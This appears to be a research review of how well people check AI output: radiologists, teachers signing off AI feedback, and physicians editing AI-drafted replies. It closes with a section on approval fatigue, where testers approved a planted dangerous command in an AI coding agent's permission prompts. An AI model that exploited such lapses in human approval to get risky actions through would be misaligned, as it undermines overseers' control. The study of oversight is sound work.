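The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point difference for the inexperienced group may therefore reflect right suggestions raising their accuracy as well as wrong ones lowering it. For example, if they would have rated 65% correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 45 points and the right ones raised it by 15. The wrong suggestions probably did some harm, since otherwise these radiologists would have been right on only about a fifth of those images without help.

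An AI suggestion may also affect how closely people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI had missed a cancer, the share of cancers that the median radiologist detected fell from 71% to 39%, and the radiologists looked at the images less often and for less time. If teachers behave the same way, an AI mark could lead them to read less of the essay, leaving them with less evidence to challenge the mark.

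### Errors that take understanding to find

The online workers did much better than the radiologists on some errors and about as badly on others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, which the worker had to judge correct or incorrect. The researchers had written all the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. They counted only answers on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure above them.

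Workers caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or row. But they caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule for what counted as a valid figure, even though every screen showed a summary of the rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction between two ways of measuring emissions, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

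The workers were not specialists, so a subject teacher would presumably catch more errors of understanding in their own field. But the gap between 82% and 31% matters for any test of reviewers. An AI comment that gives the wrong student's name is like a confused digit, whereas one that misreads the student's argument is more like a broken rule. A school that tests its teachers only with errors like wrong names will overestimate how many misreadings they catch.

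Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Those workers let more errors through, which the paper's abstract presents as a warning, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall they were slightly more accurate than the others (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the workers were. The extra step seems to have discouraged both kinds of change, and a marking system that asks teachers to justify every override, as the ICO's advice on logging would require, might have a similar effect.

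A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no difference either. Among the about 1,200 workers who had answered questions about AI at least a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably let more errors through. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall.

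Workers spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether it was right or wrong, so errors could not be detected from the time log, even when workers noticed them. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it measured how many errors people caught but not how far the suggestions shifted their judgments.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes without. They compared the answers with the combined opinion of five senior specialists. The predictions came from a real AI that was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

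When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates were about 18% closer to the AI's than when they couldn't. But they did not become more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. Cash incentives for accuracy made no significant difference.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much the radiologists relied on each source of evidence, using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. On this scale, the ideal way to combine independent pieces of evidence is to add them, giving each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26.

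Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 30%, and the AI produces a result that is six times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the chance should rise to 72%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to 43%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

If the radiologists had only given the AI's predictions too little weight, they would still have done somewhat better than with no AI. They gained nothing because they also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, when it was assessing the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, while the AI puts it at 40%. If few patients have the disease, 40% is above average and seems to be further evidence of disease. But the AI's lower figure is based on the same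 shadow, so the radiologist should lower the estimate. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% tended to raise the radiologists' estimates when they should have lowered them. The AI helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Markers could easily make the second mistake. If a teacher and a language model both mistake fluent writing for good argument, they will agree on a high mark for a weak essay. The teacher may then feel more certain of the mark, although the agreement adds very little evidence.

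Doctors with access to a language model may also use it too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Agarwal and colleagues compare their radiologists with an ideal user of the AI, whereas weight of advice measures only how far people move from their own earlier judgement towards the advice. Someone can therefore be strongly influenced by an AI and still give it too little weight. A reviewer with a weight of 0.44 has moved nearly half of the way to the AI's score, but is still underusing it if the AI is very accurate and the ideal weight is 0.8. If the ideal weight is 0.2, the same reviewer is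 overusing it.

How often the AI is wrong also matters a great deal. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the training set were wrong. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time without AI, their results imply that it would have helped them overall as long as more than about 75% of its suggestions were right. Large trials of real screening are consistent with a net benefit from accurate AI. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%.

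Such trials do not show that people catch the AI's mistakes. A team can do better with an AI that is right 95% of the time than without it, even if its people correct hardly any of the AI's mistakes. A school whose marks became more accurate after it introduced AI drafts might credit its teachers' sign-off for an improvement that came from the software.

The form of the displayed answer may also explain some of the difference. The mammography suggestion was a category, which a radiologist could only accept or replace. The chest X-ray predictions were probabilities, so a radiologist could move a little way towards one without adopting it. If so, teachers would tend to copy a letter grade or rubric level but move only part of the way towards a mark out of 100. But none of these experiments compared the two formats directly.

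Trust built up during the task is a weaker explanation. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which probably encouraged their radiologists to rely on the rest. But in the chest X-ray study, Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists the AI's accuracy figures and 50 examples of its output (2023 working paper). Only 16% later said they thought the AI was inaccurate, yet as a group they still gave it too little weight. In the emissions experiment, three right or three wrong answers at the start made no difference. People may hold a general view of AI that a few examples do not change, which would be consistent with the influence of attitudes in that experiment.

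The evidence on whether experience reduces reliance on the AI is mixed. It did in the mammography and pathology experiments. Among the Greek teachers, years of teaching did not significantly change the effect of the AI label, and in the chest X-ray study neither experience nor unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit from the AI. A head of department cannot safely assume that senior staff will resist a wrong mark, though on the medical evidence they are probably a better choice than new staff.

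Reviewers may also accept an error more easily when it is in the direction that seems safer. For a radiologist, a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed cancer, which may be why inexperienced readers followed alarming suggestions so readily. For a teacher, the safer error may be a generous mark, since students rarely complain about one. This would fit the results from Greece, where teachers corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones. It would also mean that students' appeals reveal mostly harsh errors, while lenient ones go unreported.

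## How often do teachers change AI-written comments?

When teachers had to deal with every AI-written comment, they sent about three quarters of them unchanged. In two university courses, teaching assistants were free to ignore the drafts and ignored most of them. These figures come largely from logs of real teaching, unlike the results of most of the experiments on displayed scores. The logs are less useful for judging whether sign-off became rubber-stamping, because almost none of them recorded which drafts were wrong.

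### Three quarters sent unchanged

The 1,349 drafts in the Tutoria log averaged 43 words and responded to short answers in subjects such as chemistry and computer science. The 117 teachers accepted 77.8% of the drafts overall, but they differed widely. Fifty-seven never edited a draft, while the 10% who edited most revised about two thirds of theirs.

Many of the 57 teachers who edited no drafts probably saw only a handful, so they may not have been rubber-stamping. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few must have reviewed a great many. At least one must have reviewed 146 or more, over a tenth of the log. If every teacher had edited 22% of drafts at random, someone who reviewed three would still have had a 47% chance of editing none, and someone who reviewed 12 would have had about a 5% chance. Borchers and colleagues do not report how many drafts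 the 57 reviewed, or whether teachers with more drafts edited a smaller share of them.

Tutoria's language model works from the teacher's own tag, so praise for wrong answers was probably rarer than in a tool that judges answers on its own. It still happened, and one teacher replaced a congratulatory message with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Any errors in the drafts for the 57 teachers who never edited went straight to the students.

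*Empowering Instructors with AI* (Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 65 university instructors. Borchers and colleagues cite it as evidence that educators often forward AI comments with little or no change. The two papers have four authors in common and describe similar platforms, so they are not fully independent and may share some data.

A tutoring trial in five UK secondary schools produced a very similar figure. In 2025, Google and the mathematics platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, in online chats with students aged 13 to 15. Seventeen expert tutors had to approve, edit or replace each message before the student saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that the tutors sent 74.4% of 3,617 drafts unchanged and changed only one or two characters in another 2%, usually to remove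 or swap an emoji. Google and Eedi ran this study of their own product, and they present the high acceptance rate as evidence that the model is reliable.

### What teachers changed

Most edits had little to do with errors. In Tutoria, the drafts that teachers edited were somewhat longer than the others (48 words against 42). Teachers cut them to 41 words on average, mostly keeping the meaning, and tended to replace explanations with plainer corrections. Some edits added information unavailable to the model, such as a warning about possible plagiarism.

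In the tutoring trial, 44.3% of the edits adjusted the pace of the conversation. Tutors stepped in when students lost patience with the model's repeated prompts to explain an answer they had already got right. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone. Edit rates of 22% or 26% are therefore much higher than the share of drafts in which anyone corrected a mistake.

The tutoring trial reports five factual errors, or 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. As the paper describes it, the tutors found these errors when they reviewed the 926 messages they had edited or rewritten. Any error a tutor had missed would be among the 2,691 messages sent unchanged. The 0.1% rate is accurate only if those messages contained no errors, which a check on the tutors would need to establish.

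Some evidence suggests that the teachers who did edit were responding to the drafts. Borchers and colleagues trained software to predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it, then tested it on teachers whose drafts were not used in training. Given one edited and one unedited draft, the best version picked out the edited one about 75% of the time, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 54% to 77%. The text may also have indicated which course a draft came from, so part of this accuracy could come from differences in how often teachers edit in each course.

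### When reviewers can leave a draft out

Unlike Tutoria, the Michigan tool FeedbackWriter starts with empty comment boxes. In Lu and colleagues' trial in early 2025, 354 economics students wrote two essays, each with a first draft and a revision. For the first essay, some of the 11 teaching assistants used FeedbackWriter and the others used a matching screen without AI. They swapped for the second essay. In total, they marked 1,366 drafts and revisions, 703 of them with AI.

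The rubric had about 35 items per essay. For each item, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay satisfied it, and drafted a comment. The screen showed a stock comment from earlier semesters beside the AI's comment. The assistant could insert either one with a click, write a new one, or leave the box empty.

FeedbackWriter drafted one comment for each item, nearly 25,000 in all. The assistants inserted 3,141 of them, about 13%, along with 1,348 stock comments. They edited 806 of these 4,489 insertions, so about 82% went to students unchanged.

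*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 course assistants and 88 students through four homework assignments in a machine-learning course at Princeton, where assistants could choose whether to comment. After an assistant graded an answer and pressed a button, random assignment determined whether they saw an AI draft. The assistants commented on 32.5% of the answers that came with a draft and 21.7% of those without one. When a draft was available, they reported using it in 54% of the comments they wrote, or about 18% of all the drafts they saw.

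The drafts also replaced some of the assistants' own writing. The assistants wrote their own comment on about 22% of answers when they had no draft, but when they saw one, they wrote a comment without using it on only about 15% of answers.

| Tool | What the reviewer had to do | Drafts | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoria | Accept, edit or rewrite each draft | 1,349 | 77.8% sent unchanged |
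| LearnLM | Approve, edit or replace each message | 3,617 | 74.4% sent unchanged |
| FeedbackWriter | Insert a comment where one was useful | About 24,900 | 13% inserted, some then edited |
| Princeton's tool | Decide whether to comment at all | 1,410 | 18% used, some of them edited |

An acceptance rate depends heavily on what the tool makes the reviewer do. The assistants at Michigan and Princeton were not necessarily several times as critical as the teachers in the other two studies, since nobody would send a student 35 comments on one essay, and many of the Princeton answers were correct and needed no comment. A university that switched from empty boxes to pre-filled ones could see its acceptance rate rise sharply without any change in the drafts or the staff.

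### How much of a draft survives

The Princeton study also measured how much of the AI's wording ended up in the final comment. It used ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical) based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The average score was 0.60, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that assistants adapted the drafts instead of copying them.

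The average alone does not support that conclusion, because it includes comments whose writers said they had not used the draft. Suppose the assistants copied the draft word for word in the 54% of comments where they used it, and the other comments overlapped with it by 0.13 because they dealt with the same answer. The average would still be 0.60. In interviews, several assistants described cutting drafts down or fine-tuning them, so they adapted some of them. It is unclear how many drafts went out word for word.

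Graduate assistants kept more of the drafts' wording than undergraduates (0.76 against 0.51). They also used the drafts in 82% of their comments, twice as often as the undergraduates, but rated them less useful (2.8 out of 5 against 3.3). With only seven graduates and four undergraduates, the sample is too small to generalise from.

Teaching assistants used the drafts in 60% of their comments on the first homework and 78% on the second, then in 43% and 34% on the next two. They also commented on fewer of the answers that came with a draft, down from 50% on the first homework to 21% on the last, and some blamed their growing workload. Busy assistants could skip commenting because it was optional, but for a teacher who must send something, the quickest option is to approve the drafts.

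### Wrong judgements that stayed

In FeedbackWriter, only the boxes for comments and scores started empty. The screen already showed whether the AI had judged each rubric item satisfied or missing, and that judgement remained unless the assistant reversed it. The assistants kept 21,523 of these judgements (88.7%) and reversed 2,747 (11.3%).

Michigan Engineering's news article about the trial, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, presents the reversals as a sign of how important human oversight is. In their paper, Lu and colleagues use the 88.7% to support the accuracy of their AI scorer. Both arguments assume that the assistants judged each item for themselves. The assistants said in interviews that they did, but the experiments on displayed scores suggest that seeing a judgement already on the screen may have influenced them.

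Two separate results in the paper also allow a rough estimate of how many wrong judgements got through, though Lu and colleagues do not make this inference themselves. To test their AI scorer, which used the same method as FeedbackWriter, they had an expert judge 60 essays on all 35 items, which took more than 13 hours. The scorer agreed with the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 judgements.

If the AI was equally accurate during the trial, about 15.4% of its judgements were wrong. The assistants changed 11.3% of all judgements. Even if every change corrected an error, about 4% of all judgements stayed wrong, which is roughly 1,000 judgements, or between one and two per essay. The assistants would therefore have caught at most 73% of the errors, and fewer if they sometimes reversed a correct judgement.

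The estimate has several weaknesses:

- It treats one expert as always right, although the trained assistants often disagreed with one another about the same rubric, and a second expert might have sided with the AI on some items.
- The 60 essays were a separate sample. Chance alone could move the 84.6% by a point or two in either direction, and probably more, because judgements on the same essay tend to go wrong together.
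- The paper's own counts of reversals do not match. It also reports an average of 2.83 per essay, which over 703 essays comes to about 1,990, or 8% of judgements. On that count, at least 7% were wrong and uncorrected.

The errors that got through were probably mostly lenient ones. Assistants found it easy to spot an item that the AI had wrongly marked as missing, because the mark prompted them to reread the passage. They were less likely to notice when it had wrongly passed an item, and a student whose gap is missed this way gets no comment on it. One assistant preferred a strict AI for this reason, saying that after a wrong pass "I might skip over something".

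Reversals also fell sharply between the two assignments, from 4.74 per first draft to 0.67. Lu and colleagues attribute this to clearer rubrics, developed with the instructors, which they say made the AI more accurate. That is plausible. The groups had swapped, so different assistants used the AI on each essay, and the fall does not show the same people becoming careless. But the second group may simply have checked less, and the paper does not report the AI's accuracy separately for each assignment. On first drafts in the second assignment, the assistants reversed only about 2% of the AI's judgements, so if it was still wrong on even 5% of items, they caught at most about 38% of its errors.

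### Better revisions in the same time

The AI-assisted comments seem to have helped students revise. After adjustment for differences in first drafts, students who received them scored about five percentage points higher on the revised essay, an effect of half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.5). An effect that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. Before adjustment, the gap was only about two points. Scores rose from 47% to 69% with AI and from 50% to 67% without it.

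This result is partly circular because the AI that scored the revisions used the same method as the AI that had identified what was missing for the assistants. If that method wrongly marked something as missing and the student added it, the score still went up. Lu and colleagues call for a repeat with reliable human scores. On a short test after the revision, the two groups did about equally well (59% and 56%, not a significant difference). The people who marked the test didn't know which students had received AI-assisted comments. One revision may give too little practice on each idea to affect test scores.

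The comments themselves were rarely wrong. A second language model, which Lu and colleagues had checked against their own labels, rated 97.6% of comments written with FeedbackWriter as accurate, compared with 96.0% of those written without it. So the wrong judgements that remained seem to have done harm mainly by causing students to miss comments.

The assistants spent about as long on an essay with the AI as without it. With it, they wrote 286 words of comments per essay instead of 157, and some believed they were working faster. At Princeton, Mahinpei and colleagues found no saving in time per character of feedback, but their estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. The confidence interval runs from a saving of 0.39 seconds per character to a loss of 0.97, while the average without a draft was only 0.27 seconds.

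This might suit an institution that bought the tool to improve feedback, but it is a problem for one that bought it to reduce workload. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes this problem, drawing on a year-long pilot of AI marking in UK colleges and universities. Jisc, which provides digital services to those institutions, at first thought that staff who did minimal checking lacked diligence. It later came to see minimal checking as logical, because staff had adopted the tools to save work and thoroughly reviewing every draft would defeat that purpose.

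### Good drafts, indifference or no reading

A teacher may send a comment unchanged because it is good. Tutors in the UK trial often thought the comments were good, and several said the model had produced questions they would not have thought of themselves. In Tutoria, where the answers were short and the teacher had already tagged them, most drafts may well have needed no changes.

A teacher may also read a comment, find it mediocre and leave it unchanged. Assistants using FeedbackWriter could correct the AI's highlighting of relevant sentences, but the log records only 11 corrections in 703 essays, even though the highlights were not always right. Once the assistants had found the passage they needed, they saw little value in correcting highlights that did not affect the final feedback. A busy teacher could easily treat a slightly wordy or generic comment the same way. Borchers and colleagues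 warn against equating acceptance with agreement or trust, since it may reflect time pressure or the effort of editing.

An unchanged comment may also mean that nobody read it, or that someone read it without looking at the student's work. Teachers may be more likely to approve comments than marks without checking them. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, the 19 school teachers who tried an AI grading platform valued its written feedback but distrusted its scores.

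An edit log records an unchanged comment the same way whether or not the teacher read it. More detailed logging helps only with the drafts that teachers change. *AICoFe* (2026), a feedback system for universities, shows how much the teacher changed the AI's text before sending each comment, partly so that teachers can notice their own habits. A teacher who sees many unchanged comments still has to remember whether they read them.

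Comparing teachers is somewhat more informative, because if draft quality alone determined how often teachers made changes, those who received similar drafts would edit them at similar rates. In Tutoria, the rates ranged from zero to more than two thirds. Some of that spread comes from small numbers and differences between courses, but it seems too wide for draft quality alone to explain. A department could easily test this by giving the same 30 drafts to several teachers. If one changed 20 and another changed none, at least one would be applying the wrong standard or not reading, and planting a few errors in the drafts would help to show which.

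## When an AI draft contains an error, how often does the signer catch it?

In the closest available test, physicians corrected about a third of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The comparison is relevant because clinicians also sign messages and notes drafted by software. Teachers' edit logs don't show what share of errors teachers correct, and a limited search of recent research found no study that planted errors in written AI feedback and counted how many of them teachers corrected. The Greek experiment planted wrong marks rather than wrong comments.

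### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In a simulation published in 2025 by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The researchers checked whether each physician fixed the problem before "sending" the reply. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, and only one of the 20 fixed all four.

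Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each of the four errors, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), so the catch rate for each error was between 25% and 35%. These rates are imprecise because the sample is small. If seven of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

About seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft entirely unedited. That leaves four to eight who edited the draft but did not fix the error, so roughly a third to three fifths of the edited drafts still contained the error when they were sent.

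The physicians themselves were mostly satisfied. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

### Drafts in real clinics

Clinicians seem much choosier in live use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, some from working clinics. Staff used 12% of more than 21,000 drafts in one health system and an average of 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a later phase that included nurses, but clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, it is roughly one in seven of those they used. A larger review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also describes low uptake and near-universal editing.

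These figures are compatible with the simulation. Clinicians in these pilots could ignore a draft and write their own reply, as the teaching assistants at Michigan and Princeton could. The live studies also mostly measured uptake, time and staff opinion. They show that clinicians rejected a lot of AI text, but not how many errors remained in the text they kept.

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) come closer to an answer in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. They used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's clinics, 132 of which clinicians had used. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Discarding drafts therefore helped filter out errors, particularly partial answers and the inclusion of another patient's details.

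But the checker read the drafts, not the replies that clinicians sent. Clinicians may have removed some of the 36 errors in the used drafts while editing, but we can't tell from the study how many. The checker also missed many errors in a subset of 100 messages, where it flagged only 36 drafts and a physician found errors in 57.

### Edited but still wrong

A signer can edit a draft heavily and still miss its errors, because most editing has a purpose other than correcting errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients expected. This work is useful and needs a doctor, but a doctor can do it thoroughly without noticing a wrong statement elsewhere in the answer.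 The study also found some automation bias.

A hospital experiment in New York shows that reviewers can change a lot of text while altering little of its meaning. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) asked ten resident physicians to improve summaries of 100 hospital stays (*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*). Each stay had two summaries, one written by an AI and one by the patient's physicians, and the residents didn't know which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary.

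The residents changed 31.5% of the characters in the AI text, but its meaning shifted by only 2.4% on a software measure of similarity. (That measure is crude, since deleting the word "no" may hardly change the score.) Senior physicians then compared the edited summaries, again without knowing their origin. They judged the physician's version freer of invented or mistaken content in 26% of comparisons, and the AI version freer in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the seniors rated the AI versions more complete. Still, the editing had not made the AI summaries as accurate as the human ones. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the catch rate is unknown here too.

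Some edits do concern facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu et al., 2026) examined 200 notes drafted by software that listens to the consultation. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders and 27% involved medication, while only 7% involved tone or expressions of certainty. Tutoria's teachers, by contrast, mostly shortened and simplified. Part of the difference may be that a clinician has just seen the patient and can correct a dose from memory. However, the sample included only edited notes, and the study did not look for errors that clinicians had left in.

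Asking the signers to report errors has a similar weakness, because they can't report errors they overlook. In one pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes. They reported omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, according to the review *Beyond accuracy and time saved*.

### Who removed the errors from dictated notes

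Discussions of human review often include a more encouraging figure. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *For the record* that review makes a meaningful difference, cutting clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The numbers come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, in which Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016.

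The percentages are the shares of notes with at least one mistake that could plausibly change how a reader understood the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly, such as through a billing error. To find the mistakes, the researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying it at different speeds. They compared it with three versions of the note: the software's text, the text after a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the final note after the physician who dictated it had checked and signed it.

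| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the signing physicians then removed about half of the remaining 41. If a teacher's sign-off is comparable to the physicians' work, the relevant result is the fall from 14.7% to 7.8%.

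Half is still better than the third that physicians caught in the message simulation, perhaps because these physicians were checking their own words. Some of them evidently did not read closely. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained these question marks, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

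The study is still good evidence that review can work. Checking was the transcriptionists' job, and they had the recording to check against. The errors were also easier to find, because speech software often produces obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial", whereas a language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of its text. One error in the dictated notes did read smoothly. The physician had said that the patient disagreed with a recommendation, and the software wrote that the patient "did agree".

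Even people who are specifically looking for errors miss some. Two annotators independently checked a subset of 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other had marked. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor.

### Omissions and false statements

A reviewer can catch a false statement by comparing it with the source, but to catch an omission, the reviewer has to know what should have been there. For example, an AI reply might correctly tell a patient with a mild infection to rest and drink plenty, but leave out the symptoms that should send the patient to hospital. A doctor who checks this reply line by line will find nothing to correct, because every sentence in it is true.

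The same can happen with an essay. Lu and colleagues cite research in which language models tended to concentrate on grammar and syntax, while experts more often addressed the student's knowledge and reasoning. Suppose a student argues that a minimum wage rise caused unemployment because unemployment rose the following year. The AI's comment corrects two verb forms and rightly praises the structure, but doesn't mention that a recession began that year. A teacher who reads only the comment has no reason to change it. In one study that Lu and colleagues describe, students who did not know who had written their feedback rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments, compared with under 20% of their instructors'. But students can only reject comments they receive, so this check would not catch the missing point about the recession.

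In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that AI checkers detected added or altered facts in clinical notes much more reliably than missing ones. They built pairs of notes that differed by a single error and asked the checkers to assess each note against the transcript of the consultation. When a fact had been added or altered, the checkers rated the faulty note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the setup. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, along with 6% of the complete ones.

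It is less clear that people have the same blind spot for omissions. O'Kane and colleagues say omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify. But Fox and colleagues note that physicians in the message simulation caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. That comparison is based on only four errors, so it could easily miss a real difference. Among the Stanford drafts, some subtle omissions, such as a missing warning about when to seek further care, were relatively more common in the drafts that clinicians used. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that such errors slip through, but each increase corresponds to fewer than two errors. In education, the Michigan assistants' trouble with wrongly passed rubric items is some further evidence that omissions are harder to spot.

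It is hard to measure how often signers catch omissions, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as one. An audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented passage in 50 AI drafts, describing a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the least experienced did not. The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes for those patients without AI, they left out the same item 58% of the time, so the missing details may not have mattered much. Essay feedback is always selective too, and a teacher may ignore a weak conclusion to concentrate on the evidence. To measure how many omissions teachers catch, a researcher would first have to establish which points a good comment on each essay must include.

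### What carries over to teaching

AI feedback contains enough errors for the catch rate to matter. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a language model wrote 2,389 comments on a statistics mock exam taken by 70 students. Although the instructors had given the model the correct answers, 167 of the comments (7%) contained an error, an average of more than two per student. Many of the errors were wrong words or bad translations, but some comments explained a statistical concept misleadingly. If instructors had reviewed the comments and caught a third of the errors, as the physicians did, about 111 comments with errors would still have reached the students.

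The physicians' rate may not apply to teachers. The finding most likely to apply is that experts can miss errors in their own field, since the physicians were qualified and still missed most of them. A teaching assistant who knows the subject less well might do worse. A teacher who set the question and taught the material has an advantage, particularly in spotting omissions, because they already know what a good answer needs.

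Teachers might also be less careful than doctors because less is at stake. Wrong medical advice can injure a patient and expose the doctor to a malpractice claim, whereas a misleading comment on an essay seldom has legal consequences for the teacher. But no patient was at risk in the simulation, so doctors may catch more errors in real practice, and paying people for accuracy made no measurable difference in the experiments on displayed answers. Errors were also fairly frequent in the simulation, appearing in four of 18 drafts. Teachers who see one wrong comment in 14, as in the statistics exam, may be less alert to the next.

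For tools that prefill the comment box, the simulation is probably a better guide than the low uptake of drafts in clinics.

The length of the original text may matter most in whether the signer catches an error. A patient's message is usually short enough to reread while checking the reply, although the relevant facts may be deep in a long medical record. Short-answer marking is similar, because the student's whole answer fits on the screen beside the comment. Rereading a 1,500-word essay takes several minutes, and a teacher who skips it can catch only mistakes visible in the comment itself, such as a misstated theory.

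## Does checking weaken as the workload grows?

No published study seems to have tested this directly by giving some reviewers a few AI-drafted marks or comments to approve and others many, then counting the errors each group missed. The existing logs are only indirect evidence. At Princeton, teaching assistants commented on fewer answers as the term went on, and at Michigan they reversed far fewer of the AI's judgements on the second assignment than on the first, but nobody varied the workload in either course.

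A teacher who has to approve 120 drafts instead of 30 may face three changes at once. Unless the teacher works longer, each draft gets less time. The teacher also reaches the last drafts after reviewing many more. And if the school expects more approvals because the AI has improved, a smaller share of the drafts contain errors, so the teacher finds them less often. Researchers have studied each of these changes in other kinds of work. The distinction matters because an extra hour would give the teacher more time for each draft but wouldn't make errors any more common.

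### A dangerous command among routine ones

The experiment most like sign-off at volume concerns computer commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, asked for the user's permission before each action until August 2026, unless the user changed the settings. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

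*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

Testers refused an obviously dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is only slightly higher than the roughly 3% of all prompts, most of them harmless, that users of the real product refuse.

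It is less clear that the long run of prompts caused the fall. Anthropic does not say that it randomized how late the dangerous command appeared. Testers who click through prompts without reading them may well get through more of them, so those who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been careless from the start. Even if the timing was random, testers who saw the command later were more tired, closer to the end of their task and used to seeing only harmless commands, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

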